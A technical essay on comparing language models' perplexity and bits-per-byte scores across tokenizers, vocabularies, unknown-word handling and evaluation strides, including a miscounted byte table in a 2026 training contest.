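The usual calculation of S has a small bias when a model uses subword tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains "water", "wat" and "er". The tokenizer always encodes the word as the single token "water", but the model also gives some probability to "wat" followed by "er", which spells the same word. The model's full probability for a text is the sum over every way of splitting it into tokens. The usual calculation includes only the tokenizer's split, so it can overstate the loss but never understate it.

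If the model gives the single token "water" a probability of 0.125 and the two tokens "wat" and "er" in sequence a probability of 0.001, the total probability of the word is 0.126, and its loss is 2.071 nats instead of 2.079. Computing the exact sum for a whole text is usually impractical because the number of ways to split it into tokens grows exponentially with its length.

The size of the bias depends on how much probability a model assigns to splits that its tokenizer never produces. A model that saw only the standard split of each word during training should assign little to the others. If these alternatives added 1 percent to the probability of every word in the worked example, the loss would fall from 3.30 to 3.29 nats per word and the word-level perplexity from 27.1 to 26.8, about a tenth of the yearly gain from algorithms. An effect of this size would matter when comparing two models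 with similar scores, but hardly when estimating a trend over a decade.

Models with a closed vocabulary of whole words and models that predict single bytes can split a text in only one way, so the bias affects only subword models. In these datasets, those are mostly the newer models. The bias makes them look slightly worse than they are, which if anything leads to an underestimate of progress.

### How byte counts go wrong

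A wrong byte count produced an apparent record in Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in 2026. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, participants had ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a language model, and the model and its training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. They aimed for the lowest loss on a fixed set of web text, and the organisers' simple baseline scored 1.22 bits per byte.

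Documentation on Mintlify gives the scoring formula as the loss in bits per token, multiplied by the number of tokens and divided by the number of bytes. (The same page wrongly equates 1.0 bit per byte with the size of plain ASCII text, which normally takes 8 bits per byte.) The scoring code counted bytes by looking up each token's length in a table, adding one byte for a leading space where necessary, and summing the results, rather than by measuring the text directly. This worked with the standard tokenizer, but participants who brought a new one had to supply a new table, and the rules required them to prove that the resulting score was correct.

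*Record* (simon-marcus, 2026), posted on 30 March 2026, reported a score of 1.0806 with a custom tokenizer named Scylla, against 1.1194 for the leader at the time. The next day, other participants read the code and found errors in Scylla's table of byte counts. One of them, dexhunter, decoded the whole validation set and counted 151,080,633 bytes. The table's total was 157,319,779, which is 4.13 percent too high. With the true count, the score was about 1.126, which did not beat the leader's.

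The overcount had two causes. Scylla has special tokens that capitalize the next word and delete the space before it. The table listed " he" as three bytes, but after one of these tokens it becomes "He", which has two. The table also listed three bytes for each of 27 tokens that stand for a single raw byte, because decoding one of them alone produces a three-byte replacement symbol. The score is divided by the number of bytes, so both errors made it look better. An overcount of 4 percent lowers the reported loss by about 4 percent, a larger reduction than a year of algorithmic progress produces in the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted.

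By then another participant, icryo, had combined Scylla and its faulty table with a stronger model and reported an average of 0.9485 bits per byte over three runs. In *Non-record*, andrewbaggio1 corrected the lengths of the 27 byte tokens, retokenized the validation text and ran the same code, getting 1.1289 bits per byte. The byte totals in the table below follow from the other figures in that thread.

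| | Original run | Corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.928 | 1.916 |
| Tokens | 62,363,648 | 62,609,408 |
| Total loss (million nats) | 120.2 | 120.0 |
| Implied bytes (millions) | 182.8 | 153.3 |
| Bits per byte | 0.9491 | 1.1289 |

The total losses are almost the same, so the two models predicted the text about equally well. Nearly all of the difference in score comes from the byte totals, which are 19 percent apart. The errors in the table account for only about 4 percent, and the thread does not identify where the rest came from. Its breakdown of the gap is also unreliable. It attributes 93 percent to byte accounting, but its figures, 0.133 out of 0.180, give 74 percent. It also counts the change in loss per token as raising the score by 0.010, although the loss went down.

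Even 1.1289 may be slightly too low, because the rerun did not correct for the space-deleting tokens. The rerun's implied total of 153.3 million bytes is 1.5 percent above dexhunter's count. If both refer to the same text, the true score is nearer 1.15.

The organisers' decision came in an update to the leaderboard. In *Update README leaderboard with recent record submissions*, cocohearts (2026) drafted a version on 24 April that included both Scylla entries. Three participants objected, and cocohearts promised to check again. The update that went through on 26 April contains a change titled "Remove invalid Scylla record". Scylla's developers agree that the criticism was correct in *Scylla*, a write-up of a revised tokenizer with exact byte counts.

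In the same discussion, dexhunter proposed a quick test that needs only two published numbers. Dividing the loss per token by the bits per byte and by ln 2 gives the number of bytes per token that the score implies. This should be about 3.73 for the contest's standard tokenizer with 8,192 tokens, but it was about 4.39 for another group of submissions that had counted some spaces twice. The test works only if the correct ratio for the tokenizer is already known. Scylla's original run gives 2.93, which looks unremarkable without the 2.45 from the corrected run for comparison.

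A correction factor from one submission may be wrong for another. In the comment that proposed the quick test, dexhunter estimated that simon-marcus's 1.0806 should have been about 1.28, apparently by applying the 19 percent gap from icryo's run. But dexhunter's own earlier byte count had given 1.126.

A more reliable method is to count the bytes before tokenizing the text and store that count with the test set. CaseOps, a tokenizer that was one of the submissions OpenAI singled out for praise, uses a similar method. It replaces capital letters with special tokens, much as Scylla does, but keeps a separate record of the original bytes for scoring.

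## What tokenizer and vocabulary differences remain after conversion

Even after two models' scores are converted to the same unit, the models may still have been predicting different things. Some models never had to predict the rare words in the test text. Others started with a vocabulary that already contained a good deal of information about the language.

### Unknown words

Conversion assumes that both models assigned a probability to the same text. This fails when one model has a closed vocabulary, which replaces every word outside a fixed list with a single unknown-word symbol, and the other has to predict the actual words.

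Suppose the four-word example sentence becomes "The water is turquoise", and "turquoise" is not on the word list. Two models give the first three words the same probabilities as before, and both give a probability of 1/4 that the next word is unlisted. For the last word, the closed-vocabulary model is scored only on that 1/4. The other model must also predict which unlisted word comes next, and it gives "turquoise" a probability of 1/1,024 among them.

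| | Closed vocabulary | Must spell the word |
|---|---|---|
| First three words | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| An unlisted word comes next | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| That word is "turquoise" | not required | 1/1,024 |
| Whole sentence | 1/256 | 1/262,144 |
| Perplexity per word | 4 | 22.6 |

The two models do equally well on the predictions they both had to make, but one's perplexity is more than five times the other's. Dividing by bytes instead of words doesn't make the scores comparable, because the total losses cover different tasks. In the extreme case, a model with an empty word list would predict the unknown-word symbol every time and reach a perfect perplexity of 1.

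The size of the problem depends on how often the corpus replaces a word with the unknown-word symbol. Suppose that spelling out each replaced word takes 10 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 22,000 equally likely words. The symbol makes up 4.8 percent of tokens in Penn Treebank, so spelling would add 0.48 nats per word and raise perplexity by 62 percent. The increase would be 30 percent on WikiText-2 and 4 percent on WikiText-103.

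Labels in papers and code don't reliably show which kind of model produced a score. *README.perplexity and such*, a documentation file on GitHub, calls a model "open-vocabulary" because the test text may contain words that are not on the model's word list. The model replaces such words, for example "bench-marking", with the unknown-word symbol. Most recent papers use "open-vocabulary" for a model that can give a probability to any string. It is safer to look for the unknown-word symbol itself.

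A closed-vocabulary model can be extended to cover the missing words. *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (Mielke and Eisner, 2019) combines a recurrent network that predicts words with another that predicts the letters of each word. Once the spelling is included, the total loss covers the whole text, so researchers can compare models with different tokenizers by total bits, as Mielke does in *Fair comparisons for generative language models*. But this requires the original model and the original words, so it can't correct a score copied from a paper.

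#### Subword models on text with missing words

The standard Penn Treebank file already contains the unknown-word symbol, so a subword model tested on it, like a word-level model, doesn't have to spell the missing words. But most subword tokenizers treat the symbol as an ordinary string of five characters and split it into perhaps three tokens, and the string is very rare in training text. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" reports only 26 occurrences in 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text. The symbol's first occurrence in a passage therefore incurs a high loss. After a few more occurrences, the model can pick up the pattern from the preceding text, and most of the loss then falls on the first of the three tokens.

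A model that always gave the symbol a probability of 4.8 percent, its average frequency, would lose about 3 nats each time it appeared. If a model unfamiliar with the symbol loses 5 nats instead, the difference on Penn Treebank is about 0.1 nats per word, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress. The extra loss should be larger for a model that sees only a little preceding text, because it has less evidence of the pattern.

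Some testers restore the original words that `<unk>` replaced. The subword model then has to predict a rare word such as "turquoise", while the older model only had to predict `<unk>`. This makes newer models look worse than they are. Anyone who collects scores should record which version of the text each paper used. Scoring both models only on words in the older model's vocabulary would be fairer, but papers seldom publish the per-word losses this requires.

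Ho and colleagues' check on vocabulary size can't correct for these differences, because a closed list of 10,000 words and an open vocabulary of 10,000 subwords have the same size.

### From words to subwords

Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) recount in *Between words and characters* that most language models worked with whole words until byte-pair encoding and similar methods spread and subwords became dominant in many areas. Ho and colleagues cite a fall of about 30 percent in perplexity as an effect of this change. That figure comes from *Language Models with Transformers* by Wang, Li and Smola (2019), who retrained a strong whole-word LSTM with the subword vocabularies of two early transformers, BERT (about 30,000 tokens) and GPT (about 40,000).

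Perplexity on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 reportedly fell by 17.8 points with BERT's vocabulary and by 10.6 with GPT's. These figures must be averages over the two corpora, because adding each one to the average score for its subword vocabulary gives the same starting perplexity of 57.9.

| | Whole words | BERT's vocabulary | GPT's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity | 57.9 | 40.1 | 47.3 |
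| Fall | – | 31% | 18% |
| Tokens per word that would explain the whole fall | – | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The last row comes from the conversion formula for word-level perplexity. At those ratios, the retrained models would be no better than the original. Wang, Li and Smola don't give token counts, but they evidently averaged over subwords, since they warn in a footnote that subword and word-level perplexities are not comparable.

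Other sources suggest that the true ratios are at least this high. On WikiText-103, the ratio is 1.10 tokens per word in *Megatron-LM* and 1.06 in *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*. Stanić and colleagues put the average Wikipedia article at about 3,600 words and 4,300 tokens, or 1.19 tokens per word. On Penn Treebank, splitting the unknown-word symbol into three tokens would produce a ratio of 1.10 even if every other word stayed whole. The larger fall with BERT also fits, because its smaller vocabulary should split the text into more tokens.

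The change of unit is therefore enough to explain the entire 30 percent, and the experiment gives no evidence that subwords improved the model. They may have made it worse, since at 1.19 tokens per word, the LSTM with BERT's vocabulary would have a word-level perplexity of about 81, well above the original's 57.9. Running the two tokenizers on the two test files would settle the question in minutes.

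The same confusion affects another comparison in the paper. The best model that Wang, Li and Smola built scored 31.34 on Penn Treebank, against 35.76 for the largest GPT-2, and they call the comparison fair because both models use subwords. But GPT-2's developers calculated perplexity per unit of each benchmark, which on Penn Treebank is the word. At 1.10 tokens per word, 31.34 per token becomes about 44 per word, which is worse than GPT-2's 35.76. Ho and colleagues exclude models found by automated architecture search, as this one was, but other collections may not. The paper also gives the training sets of Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 as 100 million, 200 million and 1 billion tokens. The first two figures are about a hundred times too high and the third about ten times, which matters to anyone who copies dataset sizes along with scores.

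Subwords reduce the number of parameters a model needs, because a network stores a list of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary. With 1,024 numbers per entry, the 267,735 words of WikiText-103 take up 274 million parameters, while 40,000 subwords take up 41 million. Reaching the same word-level perplexity with the smaller model is real progress, and a regression that includes parameter counts should reflect it.

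The size of any gain from a larger vocabulary depends on what the experimenter holds constant. Stanić and colleagues trained one small transformer with seven subword vocabularies, from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens, for the same number of steps. Loss per byte improved as the vocabulary grew, with diminishing returns. But tokens from the largest vocabulary cover 4.25 bytes on average, against 2.84 for the smallest, so the model with the largest vocabulary also trained on about 50 percent more text. Their speed measurements imply that the hardware processed about 520,000 bytes per second with the smallest vocabulary, 580,000 with 8,192 tokens, and 194,000 with the largest. They chose 16,384 tokens for their later experiments.

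### Why untrained models do not tie

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) argues that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many researchers treat it as independent. The paper quotes eight works that recommend the measure for fair comparison. A measure independent of the tokenizer would give the same score to all models that had learned nothing, and the paper argues that bits per byte does not.

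Bits per byte equals tokens per byte times bits per token. A newly initialized network gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with V tokens it needs log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises the bits per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects generally don't cancel. The table shows three points from Schaeffer and Koyejo's experiment with byte-pair vocabularies on English web text. The middle column follows from their results.

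| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.00 | 1.000 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.56 | 0.222 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.00 | 0.197 | 3.93 |

The lowest score is at 24,114 tokens. The common word "the" shows why. With the space before it, the word takes four bytes, so an untrained byte model gives it a probability of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. An untrained model with the string among its 24,114 tokens gives it a probability of 1 in 24,114. Byte-pair encoding put the string in the vocabulary because it is frequent in English text, so the vocabulary reflects the language before the network has learned anything.

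A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of equal length, without being trained on any data, has no such advantage. Untrained models then score exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block length.

The best vocabulary size for untrained models varies greatly between texts. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that it was 504 tokens for Hindi, 8,271 for computer code and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still falling at the largest size they tested, which was above a million tokens. The method of building the vocabulary also matters. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding whose tokens can span several words, scores 0.88 bits per byte better than the ordinary method when both vocabularies have 200,000 tokens and the models are untrained.

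### Trained models and their task scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested whether models with lower bits per byte perform better on tasks. They used models that Clara Meister released with TokEval, a set of tests for tokenizers. The models all have the same 24-layer network and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but they use 85 different tokenizers. For each of four benchmarks, Schaeffer and Koyejo measured bits per byte on the benchmark's text, including the correct answers, and correlated it with the models' scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with lower bits per byte always scored higher.

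| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Strongest the noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Programming | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The last column gives their estimate of how strong each correlation could be, in either direction, given the random variation between training runs. This variation weakens the correlations but doesn't explain why they are so small.

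Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends on only some of the bits. On a multiple-choice question, the bits needed to encode the correct answer split into those for giving any of the listed answers and those for choosing the correct one among them. Only the bits for choosing affect accuracy. In 49 models from TokEval and a similar collection, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the bits for giving any listed answer. This was true in all 16 combinations of model collection, benchmark and scoring method, although the estimate was uncertain for one kind of question.

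Tomasz Limisiewicz, a tokenizer researcher at Meta, replied that bits per byte should be measured on held-out text from the training mixture, where it is a good but imperfect early signal. Schaeffer and Koyejo's results on the TokEval models partly support this. Measured this way, bits per byte had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, close to the strongest possible given the noise. But the correlation was only −0.16 for MBPP and −0.26 for HumanEval, and it had the wrong sign for BLiMP. With multilingual text instead of the full mixture, higher bits per byte went with better scores on both BLiMP and MBPP.

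These models are also very similar, which makes any correlation harder to see. The models in a study of algorithmic progress differ much more in size, data and architecture, and a large fall in loss on a fixed text is better evidence of improvement than a small difference in loss between tokenizers. Ho and colleagues estimate the compute needed to predict text, which doesn't require a strong link between loss and task scores. Because that link is weak, though, a reader would be wrong to treat a small gain in bits per byte from a new tokenizer as a gain in ability.

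### The unigram-normalized loss

Unigram-normalized loss is another proposed way to remove the effect of vocabulary. A unigram model knows how often each token occurs and ignores all context. Subtracting its loss per token from the full model's loss per token leaves the improvement that comes from using context. Chaofan Tao and colleagues used this measure in 2024 to study the best vocabulary size, and in support of it they reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character.

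Schaeffer and Koyejo recovered the 56 data points from a published graph and found that the correlation came almost entirely from model size. The models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary, and larger models do better on both measures. When they subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. For every model size, bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tried, 96,256 tokens, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

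They disagree because the unigram-normalized loss still depends on the length of the tokens:

unigram-normalized loss = bytes per token × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte)

Suppose two models give every text the same probability, and both score 1.0 bit per byte. One tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token, and its unigram model scores 2.2 bits per byte, so the normalized loss is 4 × (1.0 − 2.2) = −4.8 bits per token. The other averages 5 bytes per token, and its unigram model scores 2.0 bits per byte, so the normalized loss is 5 × (1.0 − 2.0) = −5.0. The second model appears better, although its predictions are identical.

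The figure of 0.989 shows that the choice of measure matters little when models differ greatly in size, as they do in a dataset that covers a decade. It does not support using either measure to choose between vocabularies at a fixed size, which was the purpose of the study.

### Why no measure has all three properties

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that the difficulty is general. They list three properties that a researcher might want from a measure:

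- **Accuracy comes first.** With a given tokenizer, predictions that match the true probabilities of the text get a better expected score than any others.
- **Equal predictions get equal scores.** If two models give every text the same probability, their scores are the same, however their tokenizers split the text.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokenizer.

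No measure can have all three properties if the untrained models of two tokenizers make different predictions. The argument starts from two such tokenizers, A and B, and a measure assumed to have the first two properties.

1. Imagine a body of text generated at random by A's untrained model. For this text, that model's predictions are exactly the true probabilities.
2. A can encode any text, so some model that uses A makes the same predictions as B's untrained model. Call it the copy.
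3. The copy's predictions differ from the true probabilities, so it scores worse than A's untrained model.
4. The copy and B's untrained model make the same predictions, so they get the same score.
5. B's untrained model therefore scores worse than A's untrained model, and the two don't tie.

The formal proof makes a small adjustment so that each untrained model's probabilities add up to 1 over texts of a fixed length. It also assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities, which no network of limited size can do.

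Bits per byte has the first two properties but lacks the third. The unigram-normalized loss gives every tokenizer's unigram model a score of zero, but it lacks the second property, as the example of −4.8 and −5.0 shows. Subtracting each untrained model's score from the trained model's would make untrained models tie, but it too would give identical predictions different scores.

When estimating how well models predict text, the easiest property to give up is that all untrained models get the same score. An untrained model with a good English vocabulary gives English text a higher probability than an untrained byte model does, so a measure that scored them equally would be wrong about how well each one predicts.

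### Whether tokenizer gains count as algorithmic progress

One argument for counting tokenizer improvements as progress is that Ho and colleagues measure progress by the compute it saves, and a better tokenizer can save compute just as a better network can. People invented byte-pair encoding and its successors just as they invented new architectures, and nobody can use a language model without its tokenizer. Developers still change tokenizers to improve their models. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer that improves how the model processes text but uses up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison counted 1.46 times as many on one long prompt. On this view, bits per byte is the right measure for models tested on the same text.

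The case against counting tokenizer and vocabulary gains as progress is strongest when the goal is to measure what networks have learned, or how much architectures and training methods have improved. A vocabulary built from Wikipedia can lower the loss on WikiText because it suits that text, and the gain may not carry over to other material or to tasks. Forecasters have a further reason to exclude these gains, because the move from words to subwords happened only once. If the regression spreads that gain over ten years as part of a steady rate, extrapolating the rate assumes that similar gains will keep coming.

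Analysts can agree on the facts and still treat the tokenizer differently, because they are estimating different things. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction should include the tokenizer, because leaving it out would understate what a developer can now achieve with a fixed amount of compute. An estimate meant to isolate the network's contribution should compare models that share a tokenizer. In both cases, the analyst must first convert the scores to one unit.

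#### How much of the head start survives training

The scores of untrained models are a poor guide to the scores of trained ones. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues trained 320 models with five tokenizers and found the best result for each tokenizer at several compute budgets (*Compute Optimal Tokenization*, 2026). The table gives their results in bits per byte on English web text. For the "reduced" version of byte-pair encoding, they disabled 90 percent of the vocabulary, which makes the tokens shorter.

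| Training operations | Characters | Byte-pair, reduced | Byte-pair | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.2678 | 1.0819 | 1.0635 | 1.0682 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.0519 | 0.9554 | 0.9461 | 0.9532 |
| 10²¹ | 0.9253 | 0.8665 | 0.8659 | 0.8763 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.9027 | 0.8466 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 |

Before training, SuperBPE was 0.88 bits per byte better than ordinary byte-pair encoding in Schaeffer and Koyejo's test. After training, it is slightly worse at every budget, by about 0.005 to 0.01 bits per byte. The two studies used different web text and somewhat different vocabularies, but that can hardly explain a change of this size. The gap between single bytes and byte-pair tokens is more than 4 bits per byte without training. After training, the gap between characters (nearly all single bytes in English) and byte-pair tokens is 0.20 at the smallest budget in the table and 0.05 at the largest.

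One would expect this if training teaches a network the frequent strings that a good vocabulary already contains. The result for untrained models proves that bits per byte is not neutral between tokenizers, but it doesn't show which tokenizer will do better after training, or by how much. The initial advantage of a good vocabulary could matter more for the older models in a historical dataset, since many of them trained on fewer than a million words of Penn Treebank and had much less opportunity to learn such strings.

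### What a better tokenizer is worth in compute

Small differences in bits per byte can still be worth a lot of compute, for the same reason that small changes in loss are. The results from Limisiewicz and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much, by finding the budget at which the byte-pair models reach the score that another tokenizer reached with more. Interpolating between the budgets gives the following rough figures:

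- Character models need about 8 times as much compute as byte-pair models at budgets of 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and about 6 times as much from 5 × 10²⁰ upwards.
- SuperBPE needs about 1.1 times as much at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations and about 1.5 times as much at 2 × 10²¹.
- The reduced byte-pair vocabulary needs about 1.3 times as much at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, but saves around 5 percent at 2 × 10²¹.

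Limisiewicz and colleagues consider the individual differences between the byte-pair versions too small to rely on. But their fitted equation supports the trend, and they conclude that the best tokens get shorter as training budgets grow. The best tokenizer therefore depends on the scale of training, so a single figure for a tokenizer's value would be misleading.

Whether byte or subword models do better also depends on whether parameters or training compute is the scarce resource. In their 2026 study of byte language models, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that byte models had lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but subword models did better with the same training compute. Byte models process about four times as many tokens for the same text, so they use each parameter in more computation. They also had two training aids that the subword models lacked, which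 somewhat favors them in the comparison at equal size.

The tokenizer also affects the regression's measure of training data, which Ho and colleagues count in tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues, however, found that the best ratio of data to model size is nearly constant in bytes regardless of token length, at about 60 bytes per parameter for English. Counting in tokens makes little difference between word and subword models. With the exponent of 0.040 from the March 2024 preprint, a 20 percent difference in token count changes the data term by 0.7 percent. For a character model, the count is more than four times as high, which changes the data term by about 6 percent, nearly twice the yearly reduction.

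Mehdi Ali and colleagues reported in 2024 that an inefficient vocabulary can add up to 68 percent to the cost of training. This often-quoted figure is the upper end of their range, and it applies to multilingual models with tokenizers designed mainly for English, which split other languages into many short pieces. It has little bearing on Penn Treebank or WikiText, where both the text and the tokenizers are English.

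At a doubling time of 8.4 months, a 1.5-fold compute saving equals about five months of algorithmic progress, and a 6- to 8-fold saving equals about two years. But the larger saving comes from replacing characters with subwords, and most of the early models in the dataset used whole words. None of these experiments includes a closed-vocabulary word model, so they don't measure the compute saved by the historical change from whole words to subwords. Even an 8-fold saving would account for only 3 of the 14.4 doublings that Ho and colleagues estimate between 2014 and 2023.

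## Checking how each model was tested

The same trained model can have different perplexities on the same text, even in the same unit, depending on how its developers ran the test. Some test settings change perplexity by more than the roughly 10 percent that Ho and colleagues attribute to a year of algorithmic progress.

### Windows and strides

More preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. But a transformer can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its context length, and the WikiText test set has about 246,000. Testers therefore cut the text into windows. The method that needs the least compute lays the windows end to end, and the model starts each one without access to the previous one. The first few tokens of every window then have almost no context. *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) calls this the "early token curse". The remedy, called a sliding window,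 is to overlap the windows and use the repeated tokens only as context. The stride is the number of tokens the window moves each time.

Take the eight-word text "The water is blue where it is deep", and a model that can read four tokens at once.

1. With a stride of 4, the windows are "The water is blue" and "where it is deep". The model has to predict "where" with no context, although four words come before it.
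2. With a stride of 2, the first window is the same and all four of its tokens count. The second is "is blue where it", in which only "where" and "it" count. The third is "where it is deep", in which only "is" and "deep" count.
3. With a stride of 1, each window after the first adds a single new token, which always has three tokens of context.

The table shows how many preceding tokens the model can use for each prediction. The perplexities are based on an assumed loss of 4 nats for a token with no context, 3 with one preceding token, 2.5 with two and 2.2 with three.

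| Token | Stride 4 | Stride 2 | Stride 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| where | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| it | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| is | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| deep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Windows to run | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 18.6 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

With a window of L tokens and a stride of S, every token after the first window has at least L − S tokens of context, and the test needs about L/S times as many runs as it would with non-overlapping windows. A stride of 1 is rarely worth the extra computation. Press and colleagues found that a model with 3,072-token windows did as well with a stride of 512 as with a stride of 1. For a model like that, a collector needs to know whether the windows overlapped substantially, but not the exact stride.

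Real windows are much longer than four tokens, so the effect is smaller. Baevski and Auli (2018) measured it on the WikiText-103 test set, using transformers with 247 million parameters, in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*.

| Window length in training | Perplexity, no overlap | Perplexity, overlapping windows | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.51 | 19.03 | 7.2% |
| 2,048 | 19.53 | 18.88 | 3.3% |
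| 3,072 | 19.34 | 18.70 | 3.3% |

The penalty shrinks as the window gets longer because a smaller share of the tokens is near the start. About half the tokens in a 128-token window have fewer than 64 tokens before them, compared with about 6 percent in a 1,024-token window. Biderman and colleagues warn that tests without overlapping windows therefore favour models with longer context lengths.

Ho and colleagues estimate that stride changes perplexity by about 10 percent, citing Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, but that page shows a larger effect. A large GPT-2 model's perplexity on WikiText-2 falls 15 percent there, from 19.44 with non-overlapping windows to 16.44 with a stride of 512. Press and colleagues found a fall of only 6 percent for a model with the same window length that was trained on WikiText-103. GPT-2 was not trained on WikiText's artificial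 spacing and may have had to adjust to it in each window.

Hugging Face also describes its perplexity of 19.44 as about the same as the 19.93 in the GPT-2 paper. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) points out that Hugging Face averages over GPT-2's tokens instead of words. At 1.10 tokens per word, 19.44 would become a per-word perplexity of about 26, so the match appears to be a coincidence.

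If strides drifted in one direction over the years, they would bias the estimate of progress. *Adaptive Input Representations* contains the earliest GPT-type transformer in Ho and colleagues' dataset, and its headline score of 18.70 already used overlapping windows. By 2021, according to *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), almost all WikiText-103 results did. Ho and colleagues expect that testers then chose larger strides for larger models to save compute. They also tested 25 models themselves with the lm-evaluation-harness, which does not overlap its windows. This drift toward less overlap probably makes newer transformers look slightly worse than they are, and progress slightly slower than it was. The problem hardly affects recurrent networks, because they can carry their running summary from one stretch of text to the next.

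Papers often give the stride only in an appendix or the code. Useful search terms are "stride", "context window" and "evaluation length". For example, the appendix of *EIT* (2022) lists a maximum of 3,072 tokens and a context window of 2,560 for WikiText-103, so the stride is the difference, 512. If a paper doesn't state the stride, the score it reports for a baseline can indicate whether the test windows overlapped. Baevski and Auli's best model scores about 19.3 without overlap and 18.7 with it. This only works if the researchers ran the baseline themselves instead of copying its score.

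### Is a longer context an error or real progress?

Context lengths grew over the period that Ho and colleagues study, but their main equation has no term for context length. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, they combined two published relations between context length and loss with ballpark context lengths for each year. They estimated that the annual reduction in loss from longer contexts would typically be 10 to 60 percent as large as the reduction they attribute to algorithms. For example, if algorithms lower perplexity by 10 percent a year, longer contexts would lower it by roughly 1 to 6 percent a year.

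Part of such a gain can come from the test alone. *Train Short, Test Long* makes it possible to separate that part from the rest. It compares ways of telling a transformer where each token stands in the text, including the older sinusoidal method and a new one called ALiBi, which reduces the attention a model pays to distant tokens. These are perplexities on the WikiText-103 validation set for models trained and tested at the same window length:

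| Method and test | 512 tokens | 3,072 tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, no overlap | 20.05 | 18.67 | 6.9% |
| Sinusoidal, stride 1 | 18.35 | 18.03 | 1.7% |
| ALiBi, no overlap | 19.73 | 17.60 | 10.8% |
| ALiBi, stride 1 | 17.98 | 16.96 | 5.7% |

With the older method, about three-quarters of the apparent gain from longer windows disappears once nearly every token has full context. The rest is hardly more than the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of 0.24 for the 3,072-token model. With ALiBi, about half the gain remains, and that half looks like real progress because a better algorithm made the extra context useful.

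Testing a model on longer windows than it trained on is less informative. The perplexity of the ALiBi model trained on 512-token windows improved from 19.73 to 18.40 when the test windows grew to 3,072 tokens without overlap. At a stride of 1, the same change made perplexity slightly worse, from 17.98 to 18.30. The improvement without overlap came only from having fewer tokens with too little context.

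Ho and colleagues lean towards counting longer contexts as progress, since several algorithmic innovations were designed to allow them, and a model that can use more of a document predicts it better. But training with longer windows also takes more compute, which the regression's formula, 6 × N × D, leaves out. Press and colleagues' model processed 26,100 tokens a second in training with 512-token windows but only 13,900 with 3,072-token windows. The regression would count the whole improvement as algorithmic progress, though some of it came from nearly twice the training time. The fairest approach is to add the extra training compute to the formula's figure, then count whatever gain remains when both models have full context.

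The upper end of the 10 to 60 percent range seems too high for WikiText-103, at least in later years. Its articles average about 3,600 tokens, so extending the context window beyond a few thousand tokens adds little relevant text.

Recent work also suggests that a model with low perplexity on long texts may not be good at using them. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-2-7B on arithmetic problems longer than its training windows. Compressing the token positions into the range used in training cut perplexity at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to 15.38. But perplexity on the digits of the answer was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would have given. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found only a slight correlation between models' training loss and their long-context ability, even for loss from the stage that trained them on long texts.

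Some researchers now report perplexity at several lengths. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) gives it at ten lengths from 3,000 to 20,000 tokens on each of six datasets. Readers can then compare models at equal length, which they can't do with the single scores in older papers.

### Cleaning up the text before the test

The artificial spacing and symbols in the standard Penn Treebank and WikiText files put web-trained models at a disadvantage. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, therefore removed as many of them as they could before testing GPT-2. Their rules were reversible, like those in *Megatron-LM*, so they didn't make the text easier to predict by discarding information.

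The clean-up lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. Ho and colleagues describe this as about 10 percent on WikiText-103, which is probably too low. GPT-2 scored 17.48 there after the clean-up, so a drop of that size would be 13 to 22 percent. On Penn Treebank, where it scored 35.76, the same drop would be 7 to 12 percent. Radford and colleagues give only one range for all their benchmarks, so both of these percentage ranges are uncertain.

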